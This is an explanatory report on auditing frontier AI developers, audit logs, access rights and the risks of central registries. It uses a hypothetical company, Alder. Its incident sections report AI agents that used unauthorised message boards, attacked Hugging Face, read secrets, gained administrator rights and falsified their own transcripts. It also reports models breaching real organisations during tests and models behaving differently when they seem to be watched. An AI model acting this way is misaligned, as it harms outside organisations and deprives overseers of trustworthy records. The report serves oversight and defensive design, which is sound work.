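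Document reviews and technical evaluations can't replace each other. Before the credit agency Equifax lost its customers' data in 2017, it had risk registers and written procedures, but its staff left known security holes open. An auditor who read only the documents might have approved of them. Technical evaluations can also miss problems. Krywko describes an August experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in which models behaved differently depending on who seemed to be talking to them. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI laboratories. Chiodo would therefore sample conversations in which nothing suggests to the model that it is being tested, which requires logs of ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

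Audit findings also go out of date. Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major AI models. An annual audit would therefore reach some versions only after a newer model had replaced them. They suggest keeping the annual cycle for governance, which changes slowly, and adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after unexpected events, though these give only limited assurance. Software could run some checks continuously. A program that compared every newly loaded hash with the list of approvals would have reported e04f on 12 June instead of in September.

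### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028, but law firms disagree about what it covers. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Wilson Sonsini describes the audit the same way, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Levi and colleagues read it more broadly, as covering the act's obligations in general and the developer's internal controls. On the narrow reading, an auditor might never check whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours.

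The framework section matters most for an audit of Tern's release. If Alder promises in its framework to run tests and get approval before every launch, the auditor can look for both. If it promises only "appropriate review", a telephone call might be enough. According to Wilson Sonsini, the audit report must address whether the developer "substantially" complied. Alder could argue that one late approval among more than 1,200 changes is substantial compliance. The auditor could reply that a new set of weights matters more than a thousand prompt edits.

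According to Levi and colleagues, the act also requires the auditor to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the auditor must be screened for conflicts of interest. However, Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an AI company, so the first auditors in 2028 will have to borrow methods from finance and computer security.

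The developer may impose security and confidentiality protocols on an auditor's access, and the auditor can't examine records the developer no longer has. The law firms' summaries mention no duty to keep launch logs or raw test results. If Alder deletes its logs after 90 days, an auditor who comes once a year can directly test only the last 90 days of the period. If the broader reading of her task is right, she could report the missing logs as a weakness in Alder's controls.

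### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on audits, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company commits to monitoring its models during training and deployment, having an internal team check that this monitoring works, engaging an independent outside "auditor or evaluator", and appointing an independent board committee to receive their reports.

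The accord applies to training as well as release. It also provides for a board committee, and Illinois's audit rules include nothing similar, as far as the law firms describe them. But nobody can enforce the accord. National Law Review says it does not define an independent auditor, prescribe testing methods or require companies to publish the results, so an outsider may have to take a company's word that it passed. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so they will help decide what their own audits involve.

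The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" could also matter. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces wording in which the outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Alder could hire a laboratory to attack Tern's filter for a week and plausibly claim to have met this commitment, but the laboratory would learn how well the filter works without learning that a third of the cyberattack tests never ran.

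The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force under Jay Clayton, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October. That puts the deadline around the beginning of February 2027.

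### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies host outside evaluators on site. According to Krywko, Anthropic would give them access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Such evaluators could watch people make a decision, whereas Alder's auditor had to reconstruct a telephone call from June.

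The evaluators would eat lunch with the people they evaluate. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects friendships to make criticism harder. Both also distrust Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei rules out removing a finding for being unfavourable, but a company can often describe an embarrassing detail as proprietary. The evaluators could at least say publicly whether the company removed anything important.

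Gomez and colleagues expect fully outsourced auditors to know less about the company's systems and to need its most sensitive data sent outside the company. The company's own staff have the knowledge and the clearance, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The specialists could work in a clean room, an isolated computer environment from which they can't copy anything. OpenAI has used another safeguard, limiting how long Apollo Research could access two models' private reasoning and how many queries it could make.

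Finding enough auditors may be harder. Chiodo wants an audit team with a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. In an example plan, Gomez and colleagues set aside 100 days to audit a single set of cyberattack evaluations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had an unusually large set of records. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used without permission. Hugging Face separately recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

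These records did not lead to a quick discovery. The agents began using the main message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 July. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company without yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI identified an intrusion into its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

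There had been earlier warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Several OpenAI researchers told the outside investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) maintains that its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI was already recording the relevant events in its research systems but did not monitor them equally well. The company plans better alerts, more monitoring of the models' reasoning and a centralised incident response.

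OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike early in its response, and later the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research (OpenAI, 2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

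OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A fuller set followed in August, with 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which were already in the first set. To test the new collection for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, much as Alder's auditor did with the launch logs. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but because many transcripts had parts missing, the records covered only a little over 90% of it.

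The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. A training or evaluation program could have recorded the time of each action with almost no overhead.

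More than 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, in all the known cases as small and obvious experiments. The investigators found no successful deletions on the message board, but they could not rule them out, because agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Axios reports that agents had also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. Outside witnesses like those that protect Alder's log would have reduced the uncertainty about deletions.

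The investigators could not read everything themselves because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an average of 2 million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 working years to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using around $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. These agents overlooked data and sometimes invented differences between datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had.

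The findings are therefore most reliable on points that a person could check directly, such as the existence of the board and the approximate number of participants. They are less reliable on the agents' motives. An AI reader sorted 100 agents by their reasons for joining the attack and found that 97 wanted information about the program that scored their tasks, but the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

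OpenAI also limited the scope of the analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the period, though nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents and their behaviour. Their task excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. It also excluded who approved the evaluation and who was responsible for keeping the agents isolated. An investigator could answer those last two questions in minutes from a good audit trail, but would be unlikely to find the answers in the agents' transcripts.

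Critics also objected to OpenAI's control over publication. The company could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, and it limited the public report to thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the credits, but they admit that some drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

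METR has since asked AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such a log would have linked the unauthorised message boards of May to the one in July if someone had thought the May boards worth recording.

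### Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare access

On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September.

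If the first breach happened in April, Anthropic disclosed it between 91 and 120 days later. The company could still identify the models responsible and knew that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems, so some records of the evaluations must have survived for months, whether at Anthropic or at the affected organisations. The timing would fit a search of old logs after the Hugging Face attack, which would mean that the evidence had been available since spring but nobody had recognised it. It would also fit an earlier discovery followed by a slow decision to publish. An investigator would want to know when a person first read the relevant transcripts and whether an automated alert came first.

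The same uncertainty affects a case in Australia. On 10 September OpenAI told the Australian government about access on 18 June to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The two dates don't show how much of the 84 days between them OpenAI took to discover the access and how much it took to report it.

The difference matters for any deadline that runs from discovery, as New York's will from 2027. Under a 72-hour rule of this kind, OpenAI's notice would have been on time if the company had recognised the incident on 7 September, but seven weeks late if it had done so on 20 July, when it was already examining the Hugging Face attack. An investigator could check the date of the access in Medicare's logs but would have to find the date of discovery in OpenAI's.

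## Who may read, write and delete the records

An Australian official who wanted to know when OpenAI discovered the Medicare access would need OpenAI to share internal records, which might also describe security flaws or unreleased models. A company that decides in advance who may see which records can answer such a request faster and has less opportunity to invent restrictions after an accident.

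### Rights for each role

Alder could give each role separate rights to write, read, export, correct and delete. Reading and exporting need separate rights because someone who can only view entries on Alder's screens can't easily take away a million of them. An invented set of rights for Tern's records might look like this:

| Role | Write | Read | Export | Correct | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
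| Engineers | Entries about their own runs, through the logging tools | Their own projects | No | Their own entries | No |
| Approvers | Their own decisions | Evidence on models they decide about | No | Their own decisions | No |
| Security staff | Alarms, changes to access rights | Access logs; other records during an incident | With a second person's approval | Their own entries | Expired records, with a second person's approval |
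| Board members | Board decisions | Approvals, waivers, dissents, audit reports | Through the board secretary | Board decisions | No |
| Auditors | Findings | Records within the audit's scope, until it ends | Evidence for the report | Their own findings | No |
| Regulators | Requests and orders | Filings, and whatever else the law lets them demand | Yes, for official use | Their own entries | No |
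| Courts | Orders | Records they order Alder to produce | Yes, for the case | Can order a correction | Can order or forbid it |
| Public | No | Published reports, registration status | Published reports | Can report an error | No |

Under role-based access, a right belongs to a job instead of a person. When an engineer moves from the evaluation team to sales, she loses that team's access rights the same day. Otherwise long-serving staff would keep the rights from every job they had held, and could browse or sell the records of projects they left years ago.

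Separation of duties makes it harder for one person to do something wrong and hide it. The engineer who launches a run can't approve the release, and the administrator of the log's servers can't write approvals. Anyone responsible for a model would have no access to the log's storage, so the manager who changed Tern's cyberattack score from 38 to 18 would have needed an administrator's help.

Alder could require two people from different teams to approve large exports and changes to access rights. This would stop a dishonest administrator, or a thief with one stolen password, from copying the whole archive alone. The rule works only if the second person reads the request, so Alder should reserve it for rare actions.

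Time-limited access ends even if nobody remembers to cancel it. If the auditor's account expires when she leaves in September, a thief who steals her laptop in November can't use it to open Alder's records.

Logging every read helps catch people who misuse legitimate access, such as an engineer who opens Tern's evaluations forty times in the week before he joins a competitor. The log can't stop him, and it helps only if somebody reviews it. The reviewer should not be on the security staff, since the log also records what they read. Ojewale and colleagues would record each export as a separate event, which shows who inspected which evidence and when. Their library doesn't control access, and they note that a company logging sensitive details would have to add access controls and encryption.

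### AI agents

An AI agent that does engineering work for Alder needs its own identity. Each running copy should have its own key, temporary rights, and a link to the person who gave it the task. If agents borrow an engineer's account, an investigator can't tell the engineer's actions from the agents'.

Agents should not be able to edit the records of their own actions, since some falsified their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. Alder should run the logging program on machines where its agents have no accounts, and record each command as it arrives instead of relying on the agent's summary. The agent can add an explanation, which the program labels as the agent's statement.

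Two-person approval is also no safeguard if both approvers are copies of Tern, so at least one has to be human. Agents should not have access to the rules that trigger alarms, since they could use them to work out which actions would go unnoticed. If an auditor uses an AI agent to read transcripts, the agent should have no more access than she does and should lose that access when she does.

### Checking a fact without the file

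Suppose the bank's auditor wants to know whether Alder tested c7d2 before the bank built its variant on it. Alder won't send her the evaluation because it describes cyberattack tasks in detail. It can send her a signed pointer, a type of reference that Ojewale and colleagues propose. The pointer contains hashes, a version number, the log's location and identifier, and the entry's number.

In this case, Alder would sign a statement that entry 2, with hash e91c, records a completed evaluation of c7d2 on 28 May. The auditor can verify the signature and ask for an inclusion proof that connects the entry to a root held by an outside witness. If a court later obtains the full entry, the auditor can check that it has the same hash. But she would not learn that a hundred of the tests never ran, because the pointer contains only Alder's claim.

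Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do read the contents under an older arrangement for drug applications. A supplier can describe its manufacturing process to the FDA in a confidential drug master file and authorise a drug company to refer to that file in its own application. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an application* (2013), separate disclosure rules determine whether the drug company may see the file. An AI registry could similarly let the bank's entry refer to Alder's confidential entry, which the registry's staff would check.

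For questions that require judgement, an outsider may need to read the document in a supervised room. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a similar arrangement for particularly sensitive design information. Under its standard agreement, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a state can ask inspectors to examine the information on the state's premises, and doesn't have to hand it over if they can easily examine it there again.

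Alder could let the auditor read the evaluation in a clean room, and its staff could check her notes for attack details before she leaves. The staff would see which pages interested her, and they could replace a document before her next visit. If she leaves with the document's hash, she can detect the replacement.

A database can also let an official check a fact without seeing the record, such as by answering only "yes" or "no" when asked whether Tern's training used more than 10^26 operations. One answer reveals little, but many together can reveal the exact figure. If a competitor can choose the threshold each time, every answer halves the range of possible values, and after 20 questions the range is about a million times narrower. The office should therefore fix the permitted questions, limit how many each user can ask, and log every question asked.

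### An archive that three of five parties can open

Some records may be too sensitive for any single organisation to hold in readable form, but an investigator might still need them years later. Alder could encrypt Tern's raw transcripts and split the key among its board secretary, an accounting firm, a regulator, a university and a court-appointed trustee. Opening the archive would require any three of the five to combine their shares.

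The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is 42, and all results are remainders after division by 97. Alder's program picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and calculates the share of party number *x* as

share = 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*².

The five shares are 52, 68, 90, 21 and 55. The formula gives the key when *x* is 0, and any three points on the curve are enough to work out that value. The first three parties would calculate

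key = 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42.

Any other three parties can do the same with different multipliers. If only the first two cooperate, they can work out that the third share equals the key plus 48, again as a remainder. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 96, so all 97 keys remain equally likely. Real keys have about 78 digits, too many to guess.

This protection makes urgent access slower. If each party independently has an 80% chance of responding within a day, at least three will respond in that time for 94% of requests. Requiring all five would reduce the figure to 33%. New York gives developers 24 hours to warn an authority of imminent danger, so Alder should store the records its incident team needs somewhere other than the archive. Nobody can open the archive if three parties lose their shares.

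Any three parties with a copy of the archive can also open it improperly. If each party independently had a 10% chance of agreeing to do this, at least three would agree less than 1% of the time. But one government might put pressure on the regulator, the trustee and a public university at once, so Alder should choose parties that answer to different authorities. After a legitimate opening, anyone who copied the assembled key could use it again. If each month's records had a separate key, a copied key would open only one month's records.

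### What a registry keeps from the public

McKernon and colleagues recommend that, in the early period of their proposed registry, only approved government officials be able to read its entries. Everyone else could learn only whether a particular developer had registered a particular model. They argue that thieves or saboteurs could use the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model, and that criminals could learn from test results which dangerous abilities to look for. They also argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers. However, less scrutiny would also make the registry's mistakes harder to notice.

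Even a public search for registered models can reveal launch plans, because developers register before release. A competitor who searched for "Tern 2" could discover that Alder was about to launch it. The FDA avoids this problem with experimental drugs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), it won't disclose that an application to test a new drug exists unless this is already public. The registry's search page could likewise cover only released models, since these are the ones customers need to check.

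Other confidential government systems divide access differently. The table draws on the IAEA texts in the NPT Briefing Book, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* and the FDA rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). The US select-agent programme regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins.

| System | Who gets the details | What the public can get |
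|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Staff who need them for their duties; the Board of Governors, as far as necessary | Summaries of nuclear material, if the Board decides and the states concerned agree |
| Select-agent programme | Federal agencies; Congress | General policies and statistics, under the ordinary disclosure rules |
| FDA drug applications before approval | The FDA and the applicant | No data, except summaries that the Commissioner chooses to release for a specific issue |
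| 2024 registry design | Approved government officials | Whether a model is registered |

Under the IAEA's rules, a state can't use confidentiality to block an inspection. A state can request managed access, which restricts what inspectors see in order to protect secrets. But the restrictions can't stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to provide credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material. Under a similar rule, Alder could cover its screens during an inspection but couldn't stop inspectors from counting its chips.

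The IAEA has been criticized both for being too secretive and for not protecting confidential information well enough. McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, describe a 19-year-old transparency policy that was itself secret. Iran complained in a document on the IAEA website that the credibility of inspections depends on protecting confidential information. Iran had an interest in keeping findings about itself private, but any state or company that expects leaks has a reason to declare less.

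The select-agent law exempts some records from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. Covered agencies can't release registration documents, the parts of the database that identify particular sites, or notices of theft and loss in response to such requests. The exemption still applies when one federal agency passes the records to another, but it doesn't authorise agencies to withhold anything from Congress. The programme's regulation, in the online eCFR, treats timely access as part of information security, along with secrecy and protection against improper changes.

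An AI law would likewise need an exemption that still applies when the records are shared. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's AI office, DIGIT, may pass incident reports to other government bodies. DIGIT must also provide a confidential channel for the summaries of risk from internal use. From 2028 it will give the governor and legislative leaders anonymised, combined information on incidents each year. Because there are so few large developers, readers may still be able to guess which company had the incident.

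A government can also change its disclosure policy after companies have submitted their records. In autumn 2025 the FDA announced that it would promptly publish its letters refusing to approve drugs, and released 89 earlier ones about pending or withdrawn applications. Lawyers objected in Mondaq's *Transparency so radical it overlooks law and tradition* that this appeared to break the FDA's own regulations. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reports that the agency suspended the policy in April 2026 after a drug company's petition, but posted more letters in July.

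Patients and doctors have a legitimate interest in knowing why the FDA refused a drug. CSPI's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025) recommends disclosing refusal letters for withdrawn applications, which it says may require a change in the law. If a statute specifies which AI records are confidential, developers can file with more confidence, but the office that receives the records then can't publish an important safety finding on its own initiative.

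### Redacting, correcting and deleting

An official who redacts a document may not recognise every secret in it. Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* warns that even redacted letters can hint at a company's technical problems. The law firm knew of no company that the FDA had asked to check the redactions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires anyone who wants information withheld to mark the relevant part and give full reasons. An AI registry could require the same, decide itself what to withhold, and let Alder check the redacted copy before publication.

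Redaction also changes a document's hash, so the original signature no longer verifies. Alder can avoid this by hashing each part of an approval record separately, combining the hashes in a Merkle tree and signing the root. To hide the committee's reasons, it would replace that part with its hash. A reader could then calculate the root and confirm that the visible parts are unchanged. As with log entries, Alder would need to add a random number to each part before hashing it.

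Alder would correct an entry by adding a new one and keeping the old one in the append-only log. After the September audit, the head of evaluations would write that entry 2 was wrong because only 200 of the 300 tests had run, and would cite the auditor's report. Anyone who opened entry 2 would see the correction beside it. Alder could also use the export log to find and notify everyone who had received the false version. A regulator who disagreed with an entry could add an objection but could not rewrite the entry.

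Deletion is harder, because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. Alder can keep sensitive text outside the log and record only a hash of the text combined with a random number. When the retention period ends, a member of the security staff starts deleting the text and the random number, and someone from the legal department confirms the deletion. The hash stays in the log, so the chain still verifies, but the hash reveals nothing useful about the deleted text.

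Alder might keep customers' conversations for 90 days and approval records for ten years, but it would have to suspend deletion when an investigation began. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal information as possible and preferring descriptive data to full text, which also leaves less for a thief to steal. They don't set a retention period.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who suspects wrongdoing may have no right to read the records that would confirm it. Alder could let all its staff see a short list of approvals, with the hash, date and approver but not the evidence. An engineer could then notice that e04f had started answering customers before anyone approved it.

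Logging every read puts this engineer at risk, because a manager who hears of a complaint can look up who opened the entry. Alder could give a board committee control of the read log and require two members to approve any search for a named employee. This would give her little protection if only three people had opened the entry, which is another reason to let everyone see the list.

She can report the problem without copying the file. If she sends a regulator the entry's number and hash, the regulator can demand the entry and check that Alder hasn't altered it. A leaked copy might be more persuasive at first, but it could expose sensitive details and give Alder grounds to punish her. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DIGIT must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A late approval would not normally count as one, so she might have to take her complaint elsewhere.

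## What a breach of centralised records could expose

An attacker who breaks into the machines that store Alder's records can bypass the permissions Alder assigns to each role. The harm depends on what the records contain and how many companies' records are stored together.

### Which records would do the most harm

McKernon and colleagues expect an AI registry to contain both trade secrets and dangerous information, and they want governments to protect it against physical attacks as well as hackers. The registry would not contain model weights, so nobody could steal Tern itself from it. The table ranks six kinds of record about Tern from least to most harmful if exposed. The ranking is a judgement based on who would suffer and whether Alder could repair the damage.

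| Record | What a thief could do with it | Could Alder repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Company contacts | Send Alder convincing fake messages from the registry | Yes, by changing the contacts and warning its staff |
| Computation totals | Judge how far ahead Alder is | Partly, since the figures soon become outdated |
| Training methods | Build a similar model without paying for the research | No, though others may discover the same methods |
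| Cluster locations | Plan sabotage or a break-in | Partly: it can add guards but can't easily move a data centre |
| Names of people with access to the weights | Bribe, threaten or deceive them to get Tern | Partly: it can give the access to others, but the first group remains exposed |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Copy a successful attack, or learn how to get past the filter | No, if the file describes a working method |

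The middle of the ranking is debatable. A large data centre is hard to hide, so a saboteur may learn little from its address that isn't in a local newspaper, unless the entry also shows that the weights are there. Stolen training methods might do more harm than their rank suggests, because a thief could use them to build a powerful model without knowing how to make it safe. McKernon and colleagues also worry that shared details could encourage developers to race to a milestone and weaken their safety measures.

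Test results vary more than the other kinds of record in how much harm a leak could do. The entry "cyberattack score 38, limit 40" is of little use to a criminal, but a transcript of Tern breaking into a test network could provide a method to copy. If the test questions also leaked, later models might learn the answers in training, and their scores would no longer be good evidence of what they can do.

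### Secrets that a thief can calculate

Suppose Alder treats the computation used in Tern's pretraining as a secret, and the registry never asks for it. A thief copies three entries that look harmless:

- the length of the run, 1,300 hours, from the training notice;
- the number and type of chips, 50,000 of a well-known model, from the cluster entry;
- the electricity used during the run, 84.5 million kilowatt-hours, from the site's energy report.

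The first two figures give 65 million chip-hours, so each chip used 1.3 kilowatts on average. If a chip of this type, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts while training and 0.4 while waiting, the chips were training about 90% of the time. The manufacturer publishes the chip's maximum speed, 10^15 operations a second, and the thief assumes that the training program reached 40% of it. With 3,600 seconds in an hour,

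training computation ≈ 65 million × 0.9 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 8.4 × 10^25 operations,

which is the figure Alder wanted to hide. Without the energy report, the thief's estimate would have been about 11% too high.

If he also learns that Alder used 35 trillion tokens, he can divide 8.4 × 10^25 by 6 × 3.5 × 10^13 to get Tern's active parameter count, 400 billion. McKernon and colleagues want a registry to track size, computation and data because all three affect a model's capabilities and are closely linked. Because of that link, leaving one of them out of the registry doesn't keep it secret if the other two are recorded.

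Dates can also reveal release plans. Tern went live 40 days after its pretraining ended. If the registry shows that Alder's next large run will end on 10 March, a competitor or stock trader can guess that the new model will go live around 19 April.

If the registry rounded its figures, such estimates would be less accurate, but so would an inspector's checks, because she uses much the same arithmetic as the thief when she compares Alder's declared runs with chip and power readings. Officials would do better to protect a whole collection as they would protect the most sensitive fact that someone could calculate from it.

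### Three breaches of government databases

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal staff, discovered two data thefts. The first, discovered in April, involved the personnel data of 4.2 million current and former employees, according to the Office of Rep. Wittman's *OPM Data Breach FAQs* (2015). While investigating it, OPM found that someone had also stolen background checks. According to OPM figures quoted by the Homeland Security Digital Library, these covered 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million who had never applied for a check, mostly applicants' spouses or partners. SecurityWeek reported that the two thefts affected 22.1 million people in total, since 3.6 million were in both groups.

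OPM (2015) acknowledged that the background checks contained some information about people's mental health and finances. It also counted about 1.1 million records with fingerprints, which victims can't change as they could a password. Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership* later put the number of stolen fingerprints higher, at 5.6 million.

The OPM hack is the closest precedent for the theft of a list of people with access to model weights. A congressional report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack* warned that adversaries now had intimate and embarrassing details about people the country trusts with its secrets. If an AI registry held background checks on Alder's engineers, a thief could learn which of them were in debt.

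OPM took its online background-check form offline for repairs and offered victims at least three years of free credit and identity monitoring, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted by breach of OPM’s background investigation databases*. It also credited its security upgrades since the end of 2013 with revealing both thefts, in a statement reproduced in the 446th Airlift Wing's *OPM announces steps to protect workers from cyber threats*. The House Oversight Committee's staff report *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which followed a year-long investigation, was much more critical. It argued, in a passage quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016), that basic security controls and faster use of newer tools could have delayed, reduced or perhaps prevented the theft. Both accounts can be true, since the upgrades may have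 come in time to reveal the theft but too late to stop it.

The second precedent is a breach at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other American organisations on computer security. Chemical plants used its online tool to file reports on how they protected dangerous substances. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to a device that connected users to the tool. CISA (2024) told the plants in June that the intruder might have seen their surveys, security plans and staff submissions.

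A plant's files could show which chemicals it stored and how much of each, where its security was weak, and what fences and alarms it had. Together, these details could have helped someone plan a theft or an attack. The AI equivalent would be a single file listing a cluster's location, security measures and the names of people who can enter.

CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence that the intruder copied data or got beyond the device. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys where someone with the intruder's type of access could not reach them. It took the system offline, investigated, and offered 18 months of identity protection to people whose details the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. This is the most reassuring of the three cases, although the lack of evidence does not prove that nothing was copied.

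The third breach was at the SEC, the stock market regulator, whose EDGAR system receives company filings. Companies could send EDGAR test files to check that it would process their real filings correctly, and some put real, unpublished earnings in them. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker took these files in 2016 and that traders made at least $4.1 million by using them to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements. A federal prosecutor quoted by Fortune (2019) said the hackers had stolen thousands of confidential filings. An AI registry with a test portal would run the same risk if Alder uploaded its real entry for Tern to see whether the form worked.

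Jay Clayton, who became SEC chairman in 2017 and now leads the federal task force on AI, learned of the breach only in August 2017, according to his *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (Clayton, 2019). Clayton (2017) told senators that when the SEC's technicians first found the problem, they had worked to repair the faulty software, and that they had reported the incident to the government's computer emergency team. But the agency was slow to recognise how much the hackers could have seen. In October 2017, more than a year after the theft, it announced that one of the files also contained the birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review*.

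The SEC then created the post of chief risk officer, tested its systems for weaknesses more often, and stopped asking for Social Security numbers and birth dates on several forms (Clayton, 2018). The SEC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* for EDGAR now states that the system collects no Social Security numbers.

### Five archives or one

Suppose Alder and four competitors each keep their own records, and each has a 4% chance of a breach in any year, independent of the others. Then

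probability of at least one breach = 1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 18%

probability of five breaches = 0.04^5 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

The expected number of companies exposed is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 a year, or one company every five years. If a regulator copies all five archives into a central one with its own 4% risk, the expected number almost doubles, because a thief can get a company's records from either copy. The chance of exposing all five companies' records rises to about 4%, because one successful attack on the central archive is enough. The table compares these two arrangements with three others.

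| Arrangement | At least one company exposed | Expected number exposed | All five exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate archives | 18% | 0.20 | 0.00001% |
| Five archives and a central copy | 22% | 0.39 | 4% |
| Central archive only, 4% risk | 4% | 0.20 | 4% |
| Central archive only, 0.5% risk | 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.5% |
| Five archives with a shared supplier | 15% | 0.20 | 1% |

A central archive would be safer than five separate ones by most of these measures if it replaced them and were strongly defended, as in the fourth row. The companies' engineers need many of the records every day, but the companies could hand over those that few people consult, such as the transcripts of old cyberattack tests, and delete their own copies.

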